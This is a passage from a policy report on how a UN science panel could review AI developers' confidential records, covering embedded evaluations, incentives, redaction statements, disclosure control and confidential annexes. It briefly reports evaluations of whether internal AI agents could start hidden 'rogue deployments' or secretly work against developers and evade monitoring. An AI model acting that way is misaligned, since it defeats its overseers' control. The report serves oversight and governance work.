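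A review can also create evidence for a lawsuit. Suppose evaluators report to a company in March that its monitoring misses a tenth of its agents' dangerous actions, and in June an agent damages a hospital's network. The hospital's lawyers could use the March report to argue that the company knew about the fault. If the company had fixed the fault in April, the same report would help its defence.

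Bad publicity is easier to document. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, under a headline about the company "rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Some people in the field responded to the findings on research speed by calling for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

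Reviews take up staff time too. METR thanked employees at the four companies in its pilot for "substantial effort" on a process that had no template. It also needed a law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), to help structure and negotiate the agreements. Even if a company is willing to do all this, its government may object, as the White House did when it asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI.

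Competition law is a less obvious concern. In the United States and the EU, rivals can break it by exchanging sensitive business information, even if they never agree on prices. Giving records to a panel is not such an exchange in itself, but a report that revealed each company's computing budget could help the companies match one another's plans.

American competition agencies used to publish guidance on surveys of competitors. They wrote it for health care, but lawyers applied it more widely. The agencies would not normally object to a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed and no company made up more than 25% of any figure. They withdrew the guidance in 2023, but it still indicates what worries competition lawyers. A survey of AI developers could easily exceed the 25% limit, for example if one of five companies had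 40% of the group's computing power. An agreement among developers to slow their research would be much riskier than a survey, because a court might treat it as a deal to limit output.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Outside testing of models is well established. OpenAI has supported it since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. Letting outsiders see a company's internal work is much newer.

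In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides what falls into these categories, which include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may tell the public whether it considers a redaction justified, so Anthropic would risk public criticism if it removed too much.

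OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research described the terms of its agreement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did the same in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for the other two in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

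| Organisation | What it examines | A notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | A team of six has four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
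| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | It has six weeks, takes no payment and cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms for interviews would be a particular problem for a panel. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo may say so. Under these terms, if a researcher told a panel member that AI had barely changed their team's work, the panel could not report it without other evidence or the company's confirmation.

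In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has plausibly met a commitment it made to the White House, but not Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, so for now it seems fairer to call the promise delayed than broken.

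At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, though several did so later. A panel should therefore get a start date in writing rather than rely on a chief executive's announcement.

### Other developers and the White House accord

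Google and Meta have some experience with outside reviews because they took part in METR's pilot. METR also lists Amazon among its past partners, but not Microsoft or xAI. Charnock and colleagues note that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and xAI's Elon Musk have signalled general support for embedded assessments, but this doesn't commit either company to anything specific.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that developers signed in September, goes a little further. Anthropic says it includes a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Microsoft is not among the companies that agreed.

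A company could presumably keep this pledge by hiring an auditor it likes, so the accord does not directly help a panel gain access. But if the companies meet the deadline, each will have an outsider who knows something about its internal practices, and the panel could ask for permission to question that person.

None of these six companies is Chinese, nor were any of the four in METR's pilot. Many leading Chinese developers publish their model weights, though, so outsiders can test the models without asking. In 2025, for example, CAISI tested several DeepSeek models on its own servers. A panel could therefore examine many Chinese models more deeply than the leading American ones, but it would know just as little about the pace of research inside Chinese companies.

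Chinese law also requires a government security review before companies send "important data" abroad, and officials could decide that research records qualify. A Chinese developer would probably still accept a UN panel with two Chinese members more readily than an evaluator from California. That could make the panel one of the few bodies able to ask American and Chinese companies the same questions.

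### Evaluators they choose and a panel they do not

Developers probably give METR and similar groups access because they know the groups' work and can end the arrangement. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Gyges notes that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR's unwelcome findings in November suggest that these ties have not silenced it. But a company takes less risk by choosing a familiar evaluator than by admitting strangers appointed through the UN.

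Some panel members might meet Anthropic's published criteria for evaluators. The company wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, own no shares in the company, and do not depend on it financially or operationally. The panel's professors might meet the independence criteria more easily than the expertise criterion.

A review by panel members from several regions might also carry more weight abroad than one by METR alone, which would matter to a developer trying to sell its models to many governments.

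This is probably not enough to make a developer open its records today. A company that shows its secrets to a financial auditor or a potential buyer gets something it needs in return, such as approved accounts or a sale. The panel can offer nothing comparable. A developer might first agree to answer written questions, or let two or three panel members accompany an evaluator it already trusts.

### Why a careful company might stay out

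Suppose a careful company has two serious faults in its safety practices and a careless one has ten. A review would find and publish half of each company's faults. Each published fault would cost the company $50 million in lost sales and legal bills, while taking part would earn it extra trust worth $30 million.

| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Faults published if it takes part | 1 | 5 |
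| Result of taking part | −$20 million | −$220 million |
| Result of staying out | $0 | $0 |

Both companies do better by staying out. If the careful one takes part, it loses $20 million and gets a bad headline, while the careless one loses nothing. Something like this may have happened in November, when Anthropic had to explain METR's finding about its pace of research. A rival without such an assessment had no such finding to explain, even if its research was moving faster.

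The result changes if finding a fault early is valuable enough. If each discovery saved a company $60 million by preventing an accident, the careful company would gain $40 million by taking part and the careless one would gain $80 million. But a company could get the same warning from a private tester who published nothing, and avoid the $50 million cost. METR's pilot came close to this arrangement because each company received a private report and the public report avoided comparisons.

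Refusing to share would also be less attractive if customers assumed the worst about companies that refused. The most careful companies would then share to distinguish themselves, and the next most careful would follow to avoid being grouped with the rest. Economists call this unravelling. It happens only if customers notice which companies refuse and care about it.

### Changing the incentives

A panel could ask several companies to join at the same time, so that none faced the publicity alone. Each could sign the same contract with the panel's host, to take effect once four of the six companies in the accord had signed. Requiring all six would let one company block the rest. Separate contracts should also raise fewer competition-law concerns than a deal among the companies, but the companies would still need legal advice before discussing the terms with one another.

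The panel could also publish a list of developers that refused. A small precedent is the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), in which OpenAI named the American and British institutes and three private groups as having tested its model before release. Transluce will go further and report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. A panel could send every developer the same request and record whether each supplied all, some or none of the records, and why. The list should distinguish companies that chose to refuse from those whose governments barred them from sharing. In the example, if being listed cost a company $100 million in business, the careful company would take part, while the careless one would still refuse but would now lose more than the careful one.

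Legal protection would reduce the cost of being reviewed. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours for auditing that still leave injured people with a remedy. A rule in American aviation law might suit this purpose. People who sue for damages after a plane crash cannot use the federal safety board's accident report as evidence, but they can use the underlying facts. Under a similar rule, the hospital's lawyers could not quote the evaluators' March report, but they could still demand the monitoring logs and question the company's staff. If this halved the cost of each published fault to $25 million, the careful company would gain $5 million by taking part. The careless one would still lose $95 million by taking part, so it would stay out.

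Government contracts could put more pressure on careless companies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy advanced AI, especially for health and defence. They also want suppliers to carry explicit insurance against AI risks, and an insurer might insist on an audit before offering cover. If refusing a review would cost a company $250 million in contracts, even the careless company would do better by taking part.

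The US government is unlikely to require its AI suppliers to give access to a UN panel whose selection it has criticised. The 32 states that signed Norway and Finland's call for independent evaluation could set this condition in their own contracts without American agreement. The contracts would have to name the panel, because otherwise a supplier could offer a report from an auditor it had chosen. The states would also have to enforce the condition when a supplier refused, which would be hard for a health ministry that already depended on that supplier's model.

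## How can a published finding rest on secret evidence?

Experts who are given confidential access to a developer's data and models have to write findings that most readers cannot check. METR did this twice in 2026, first in a joint report on four companies and then in an assessment of Anthropic alone. Neither was for a science panel, but a panel would face the same decisions about which evidence to publish and how to describe the rest.

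### Four companies in one report

In its Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and had five steps:

1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.
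2. They also gave it non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly progress was moving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made small corrections and additions in response, but the companies had no right to approve the text.

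Under some earlier agreements, METR needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation. Under the new process, the company controlled which facts METR could publish but not what METR concluded from them. A panel could use the same arrangement. For example, if a developer had agreed to let the panel mention three security incidents, it could not then veto the panel's view of how serious they were.

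METR's *Progress Report* (2026) combines secret evidence with material that anyone could look up. It draws on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, published documents, and incidents that companies reported to METR privately. It concludes that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not keep a large one hidden from an active investigation by the company.

METR acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to hold the four companies firmly to account. Any of them could have withdrawn silently, and readers would not have known it had taken part. The companies could also redact or anonymise details about themselves, and METR disclosed this only when it judged the details highly relevant to its conclusions. It removed some interesting supporting details without marking the gaps. Because METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies, a government could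 not easily use the report to find out which one watched its agents most closely.

A science panel could solve the first problem by publishing the list of invited companies before any of them sees a draft. It might keep the rule against comparisons, since governments can learn how quickly research is speeding up without knowing which company is fastest.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR could not hide Anthropic among other companies in its second assessment. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

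METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

The evidence readers can see comes mainly from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

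Most of METR's best evidence is missing from the public text because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material, and a study of research speed needs both. Because of the redactions, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the main items METR could not describe, and the table below shows them beside what METR did publish.

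| Question | What METR published | What it could not describe |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | A benchmark trend that includes unreleased models | Key intermediate measures |
| What explains the change? | A guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it, and confidence that faster growth in training compute does not explain it | Estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning better results from the same computing power |
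| Will it continue? | A statement that METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year | Details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts |

Such a table shows readers where they depend on the evaluator. An outside statistician could argue with METR about the benchmark trend, but has almost nothing to work with on bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that omission in particular, though he accepted the redactions as the price of getting a report at all. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors.)

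METR found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. A panel would have the same difficulty. If it cited "an estimate of the gain from a new training method", it would reveal to rivals that the method exists. Citing only "one internal estimate" would reveal very little, but governments would have no idea how good the evidence is.

A list of redactions also leaves out anything the evaluators never saw. Partway through the evaluation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so there was nothing to redact. It still disclosed the change, as a panel should.

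Reading the secret version can also help evaluators correct a misleading public one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and included a caveat that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A panel member who had read a developer's private estimate could ask for a similar correction without publishing the underlying data.

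### What a redaction statement should cover

A redaction statement is an evaluator's public note on whether anyone removed material and whether the conclusions depend on that material. METR described its approach to these statements in October 2026. In the assessment it published the next month, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

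Without such a right, a company could also ask an evaluator to hide the fact that anything was redacted. The table compares METR's statements about four pieces of work.

| Work | What the company could do | What METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | Review and approve the text | Three kinds of detail were missing, and none affected the conclusions |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own information | Nothing important was missing, except where the report noted it |
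| Review of Anthropic's misalignment risks, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | Anthropic made no redactions |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence was missing |

The GPT-5 case is a good example of how to describe missing material. METR left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. Sato listed these omissions in reply to a reader's question. A panel should put such a list in the report itself so readers don't have to ask for it.

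The October review had the most straightforward statement about redactions but was based on much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report, so Anthropic had chosen all the evidence before the review began. A reader who saw only the words "no redactions" could easily think this review was more open than the November assessment, for which METR had interviewed staff and studied internal data.

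A company can also leave evidence out of its own report without redacting the evaluator's. When METR reviewed a February 2026 Anthropic report on automated research, it found no redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. METR tried to mark where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

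Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators say whether redactions are material to their conclusions. A panel could judge this by working out what it would have concluded without the withheld evidence. If the publishable records pointed to a research speed-up of about 1.5 and the full records to about 1.6, the finding would hardly depend on the withheld evidence, but it would depend heavily on that evidence if the publishable records supported only a range from 1 to 3.

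Printing both the public estimate and the full one would be more useful than a yes or no, but the gap between them can reveal confidential information. If the panel printed a public estimate of 1.5 and a full estimate of 2.5 for a single company, rivals would learn that its secret records showed much faster progress than anyone outside had seen. The panel could usually print both for a group of companies, where nobody could tell whose records had raised the figure. For one company, it might have to say only that "the size of the estimate depends on evidence we cannot publish".

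### Hiding one company among several

Aggregation combines several companies' data into a total, an average or a range, and anonymisation removes the names. The UK AI Security Institute used both in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which drew on tests of more than 30 models without naming them. It reported, for example, that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time on average, up from about 10% in early 2024. Governments could learn how quickly the risk was growing without the Institute publishing any developer's score.

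The institute also described individual models without naming them. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. That comparison can help a government decide whether to press companies for better safeguards. It would be harder to publish safely if only two companies had released models in those months, because readers could match the description to a release date.

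People can also reveal a name in conversation. Under METR's confidentiality rules, staff give each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its developer the "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the room knows which company they mean (METR, 2026). They should also avoid confirming that they have no access to something. If a journalist asks about four companies and an evaluator truthfully denies having access to three, refusing to answer about the fourth reveals that the evaluator has access there.

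METR also warns its staff against remarks such as "no lab can do this task". A confident general statement from someone who has seen unreleased models may reveal what those models can do. Panel members give interviews and lectures in their ordinary jobs, so those who read developers' records would need similar training. They could prepare a standard answer and give it whenever they are asked which companies took part, even when the truthful answer would be harmless.

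### When there are too few companies

Suppose three developers each tell a panel how many large training runs they completed last year. Their figures are 70, 20 and 10, and the panel publishes only the total of 100. The second developer can subtract its own 20 from the published total to learn that the other two completed 80 between them. The largest developer therefore completed at most 80, which is about 14% above the true figure of 70.

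Many statistics offices guard against this with a percentage rule. They withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within a set percentage, p. The test is:

*total − largest − second-largest < (p ÷ 100) × largest*

In the example, the left side is 100 − 70 − 20 = 10. If p is 15, the right side is 10.5, which is more than 10, so the office would withhold the total. If p is 10, the right side is only 7, so the rule would allow publication.

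However, publishing the 10% limit would weaken the protection. The second developer would then know that the smallest company's figure was at least a tenth of the largest company's. It could divide 80 by 1.1 to get a new upper limit of about 72.7 for the largest company's figure, which is within 4% of the truth. Statistics offices often keep the percentage secret for this reason. A panel could explain that it uses such a rule without publishing the percentage.

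The left side of the test is the sum of what every company except the two largest contributed. With only two companies, that sum is zero, so the total always fails the test. With three, only the smallest company's contribution hides the other two companies' figures from each other. If there had been eight small developers instead of one, each reporting 10 runs, the total would be 170. The second-largest developer could then work out only that the largest had completed at most 150 runs, which is more than twice the real number. But few companies train the most capable models, so the panel cannot add seven more to make its figures safer.

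Outside information makes it easier to work out one company's figure from a total. If the smallest developer had told investors about its 10 runs, the second-largest could calculate that the largest had completed exactly 70. Researchers also estimate companies' computing power from satellite images of data centres and from chip sales. The panel would therefore have to check what is already public about each company before deciding that a total was safe to publish, and repeat the check every year.

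Two totals that are each safe to publish can reveal a confidential figure when someone compares them. If the smallest developer dropped out the following year and nothing else changed, the total would fall from 100 to 90, and anyone could work out that the developer had contributed 10. Regional totals can have the same problem. If all the companies were American or Chinese, and the panel withheld the American total but published the Chinese and worldwide ones, readers could find the missing number by subtraction. The panel would have to withhold a second total as well.

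A range may be no safer to publish than a total, because each end of it is one company's figure. If AI had multiplied the speed of research at four companies by 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.4, a published range of 1.1 to 2.4 would reveal the exact lowest and highest figures, though not which companies they came from. The panel could round outwards and write "between about 1 and 2.5 times". It could also write that research had sped up by at least a quarter at three of the four companies. It should be more careful with a statement about all four, because that would reveal something about each of them.

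The panel can also ask the exposed company for permission. Statistics offices sometimes publish a total that fails their test when the dominant firm has signed a waiver. In the training-run example, the panel would need only the largest developer's consent under a 15% rule, because that developer could estimate the second developer's figure only as 30 or less, and 30 is 50% above the true figure. If the largest developer refused, the panel could still write that the three companies together had completed more than 50 large runs.

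### Annexes for named readers

Figures too revealing to publish could go into a confidential annex. The panel would have to decide who receives the annex before asking developers for data, because a developer that has already read an awkward finding has more reason to refuse to let it be shared.

The British House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted text of METR's November report, and Anthropic declined. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote again on 4 December and requested a copy in confidence by 11 December. His letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. Mowshowitz has endorsed a proposal for the US Congress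 to go further and subpoena Anthropic.

The UN already uses confidential annexes in its work on sanctions. The Security Council appoints panels of experts to investigate breaches, such as illegal arms shipments, and each panel reports to a committee of the Council's 15 members. The main report usually becomes public. The panel can send the committee a separate annex with material that might expose a source or warn a suspect. The public report often lists this annex by number and marks it as confidential, so readers know that more evidence exists and who has it.

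The AI panel would have a much longer list of possible recipients. Sending an annex to all 193 UN member states would be close to publishing it. Sending it to the 15 members of the Security Council would give five powerful governments permanent access, while most others would have to wait for a temporary seat. It might be fairer to keep one copy in a secure room and let any government send a named official to read it. Developers could object to particular details, but not to particular countries. Some developers would probably still refuse to put their budgets in a document that a rival's government could read, and the panel would have to leave those figures with them.

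Recipients may also try to change a report. In 2018, the United States accused Russia of pressing the sanctions panel on North Korea to remove material about Russian violations, and blocked publication of the amended report. Governments that receive an AI panel's annex should be able to send written comments, but the experts who read the records should decide what to change and keep a dated list of every correction and who asked for it.

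The developer is best placed to find factual errors about itself, such as a budget in the wrong currency. It should check only its own part of the annex, because the rest contains its competitors' secrets. If a correction changed the public finding, the panel should publish the new wording and say what kind of mistake it corrected, even if it could not print the figure. The 37 panel members who had not read the records could check the public report against the annex, but only if developers let them see the annex. Otherwise, an outside reviewer with permission to read both would have to compare them.

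A useful rule is that the public version of a report keeps every finding and recommendation in the confidential version, with some reworded if necessary to protect secrets. The US National Academies did this in their study of whether terrorists could attack stores of used nuclear fuel. They gave Congress a classified report in 2004 and published an open version in 2005, after a long disagreement with the US nuclear regulator over what it could contain.

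An AI panel should follow the same rule. It could put the evidence for a warning in the annex, but it should not give the public a milder warning than the annex contains. If the panel concluded in the annex that research had probably tripled in speed at one company, it could not tell the public that progress was steady across the industry. It might have to write that "at least one company is moving much faster than the others". The developer should know before it agrees to take part that the panel could publish such a sentence.

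The public text should refer to the annex at each claim that relies on it. "Annex B contains the computing budgets of four developers; officials of any member state may read it in Geneva" is much better than "confidential evidence supports this view". From the first version, a government can learn what kind of evidence exists and how to see it.

### A model finding

Suppose the UN panel had invited five developers to show how much AI was speeding up their research. Four agreed, and three panel members read their records over six months. The panel might publish the following finding and list the companies' names elsewhere in the report.

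| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | At the typical company among the four, AI assistance made research about one and a half times as fast in 2026 as it would have been without it. |
| Confidence | Moderate. A figure below 1.2 or above 2 would surprise us. We are less sure how much of the change came from AI than that research became faster. |
| Type of evidence | Experiment counts, computing budgets and staff numbers from all four companies; 50 randomly chosen research jobs at each; 40 interviews in total. Three members read the records. The others reviewed only the method. |
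| What is missing | Each company's figures, the names of its projects, and one internal estimate of gains from better training methods. A fifth company declined to take part. |
| At whose request | All four companies asked us to omit their figures and project names. One company asked us to omit the internal estimate. |
| Does the claim depend on the missing material? | The direction does not. The size does: the evidence we can publish would support anything from no change to three times as fast. |

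"Typical" means the median, which with four companies is the average of the middle two figures. For speed-ups of 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.4, the median is 1.45. If the panel published 1.45, the company at 1.3 could guess that its figure was one of the middle two and calculate the other exactly. If the panel rounded to the nearest half and published 1.5, the same company could work out only that the other figure was between about 1.2 and 2.2.

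The confidence row separates whether research became faster from how much of the change came from AI, since a single number could blur the two. Company records are better evidence for the first than for the second. METR's assessment had a similar weakness. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, according to Brinsa, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A panel that used such a poll should identify it as a poll, so that governments do not mistake it for a measurement.

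The row on what is missing mentions the fifth company because a refusal can affect the findings as much as a redaction can. The panel should therefore limit its claim to the four companies whose records it read, and not write "the industry" in its summary or press release.

A developer might object to the panel mentioning its internal estimate, since rivals could guess that it has found better training methods. The panel could change the description to "one further internal estimate" and keep the rest, but it should not let a developer remove the last row. If a company later withdrew permission to use its records, the panel would have to recalculate the claim from the other three, and a median of three would be one company's exact figure. The contract should therefore set a date after which a company can correct its data but not withdraw it.

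## What does a panel lose when readers cannot check its evidence?

Readers of such a finding would know which evidence was missing, but they could not check it. Outside researchers could not look for mistakes in the records, and governments that had no part in the review might dismiss the result as partisan. The panel members who read the records would also have to trust the company that supplied them.

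Cash, Clark, Alcock and several co-authors developed a framework that helps to separate these losses. They studied how scientific advice reached decision makers in fields such as El Niño forecasting, North Atlantic fisheries and American water management, and argued in a 2003 paper that people are more likely to act on advice they consider credible, salient and legitimate. Credible advice rests on sound evidence and reasoning, salient advice answers a question the decision maker has, and legitimate advice comes from a process that treated different interests fairly.

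Confidential evidence would make a panel's findings more salient, because it bears on questions that public sources cannot settle, but the panel would lose some credibility and legitimacy. Cash and colleagues also discuss thresholds for these qualities, which suggests that extra salience may not make up for a process that a government thinks was rigged. Audiences also judge these qualities differently. Britain might accept the word of three panel members about an American developer, while Iran might not.

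### Mistakes that outsiders could not have found

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence of how much readers of the public text can miss. In February 2026, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), which had seen non-public material, found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". One such error can matter in a small survey. If 15 people answer no and one leaves the question blank, the company cannot say that all 16 answered no.

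METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. A panel could likewise agree with a developer's conclusion while telling governments that the developer had not shown it to be true.

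METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the first of which covered misalignment, when a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In October, the reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to good safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without those examples, readers of the review could not judge whether the monitoring had missed trivial or dangerous misbehaviour.

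The second section was about automated research. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relayed the public message that AI had not yet made Anthropic's research twice as fast. Anthropic had some reason for this wording, since Brinsa reports that the company thought its private estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low. But "less than two" could mean 1.1 or METR's figure of 1.97, and a government would prepare very differently for each. METR published its correction in November, about 12 weeks after the Benzinga story.

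These are three reviews of one company by one evaluator, so they don't show how often public summaries mislead. In both August cases, the private material was more worrying than the public text. A company could also withhold reassuring evidence, for example if that evidence would reveal a valuable safety method.

Mistakes like a miscounted survey are fairly easy to correct once somebody finds them, but disagreements over what the evidence means are harder to resolve. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its assessment of research speed had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that both organisations' researchers were unsure how to combine it. Another statistician might have reached a different estimate from the same figures. If the figures had been public, as in an ordinary scientific paper, that statistician could have published a rival analysis.

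In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that published evidence lets people judge the evaluators. If a panel published only its verdict, governments would struggle to tell whether it had read the evidence carefully or was too friendly with the company.

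Full openness is difficult even for people who want it. According to Cotra, METR described its methods for investigating the attack on Hugging Face but did not publish its code or the prompts it gave to AI models. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in November but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

### The IPCC's rule on unpublished sources

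The IPCC mostly avoids this problem by using sources that its reviewers can read. In its procedures, the IPCC (2013) asks experts who contribute to a draft to supply copies of any unpublished material they cite and to explain how others can get it. Authors may use such material if they fully justify doing so and experts and reviewers can see it. In a note to reviewers, the IPCC directs them to an online form for requesting copies.

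Access to a panel's evidence matters because reviewers and readers do find mistakes. A 2007 IPCC report included a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Glaciologists traced the date to a report by WWF, a conservation group, which had taken it from a magazine article. They could do this because the IPCC had named its source and anyone could read it. The IPCC acknowledged the error in January 2010. Later that year, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, recommended in a review that the IPCC flag unpublished and non-peer-reviewed sources and specify which kinds are unacceptable, and the IPCC agreed.

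The rule would exclude evidence that reviewers cannot read, but not all secret evidence. A developer's budgets would qualify if reviewers could examine them under the same nondisclosure agreement as the panel's readers. But the IPCC sends its drafts to governments and many outside experts, and few developers would show their budgets to so many people. If the UN panel copied the rule unchanged, it could cite almost nothing it learned in confidence.

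The panel could instead appoint a few reviewers for each confidential review and mark every sentence that relies on records only they and the original readers have seen. But *Peer Review* (2022) traces the IPCC's scientific authority partly to its several rounds of review, first by the authors, then outside experts and finally governments. A few reviewers bound by nondisclosure agreements could check the arithmetic but not represent all those groups.

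### When a transparency rule excludes sound evidence

A strict rule that data must be public can also keep good evidence out. In 2018, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed requiring publicly available data for the main studies behind its important regulations. Supporters argued that people should be able to check the science behind costly rules. Many scientists objected that the agency might have to ignore studies based on private medical information.

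The best-known example was Harvard's Six Cities study, published in 1993. The researchers followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. They had promised the participants confidentiality, so they could not publish the underlying records.

Other scientists had already checked the study, though. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry fund jointly, arranged for an independent team to analyse the original data in confidence. In 2000, the team reported that it had reproduced the main result. Under a rule based only on whether data were public, this study would have been treated like one that nobody had checked.

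The EPA's milder final rule, issued in January 2021, gave less weight to studies whose data others could not independently validate, instead of excluding them outright. A federal court in Montana found that the EPA had wrongly treated the rule as a matter of internal procedure. The agency, by then under President Biden, asked the court to cancel the rule. The court did so within a month of the rule's release, without deciding whether it was good science.

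A science panel with a similar rule could publish the benchmark scores that developers choose to advertise, but would have to ignore an internal record showing that research had doubled in speed. An independent check of the record would be a more sensible requirement than public access to it.

### Why trusting restricted data can fail

Scientists regularly accept results that they cannot check themselves. In the 1980s, the philosopher John Hardwig illustrated this with a physics paper that had 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Economists use confidential tax records, and doctors use patients' files. Arguably, a panel should also be able to ask governments and its other readers to trust evidence they cannot check.

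But scientists usually have some protection if the people they trust are wrong. Other researchers can often apply for the same tax records, or run a similar study elsewhere. When physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, two large teams with separate detectors had each found it, so outsiders who could not examine all the raw data did not have to rely on one team.

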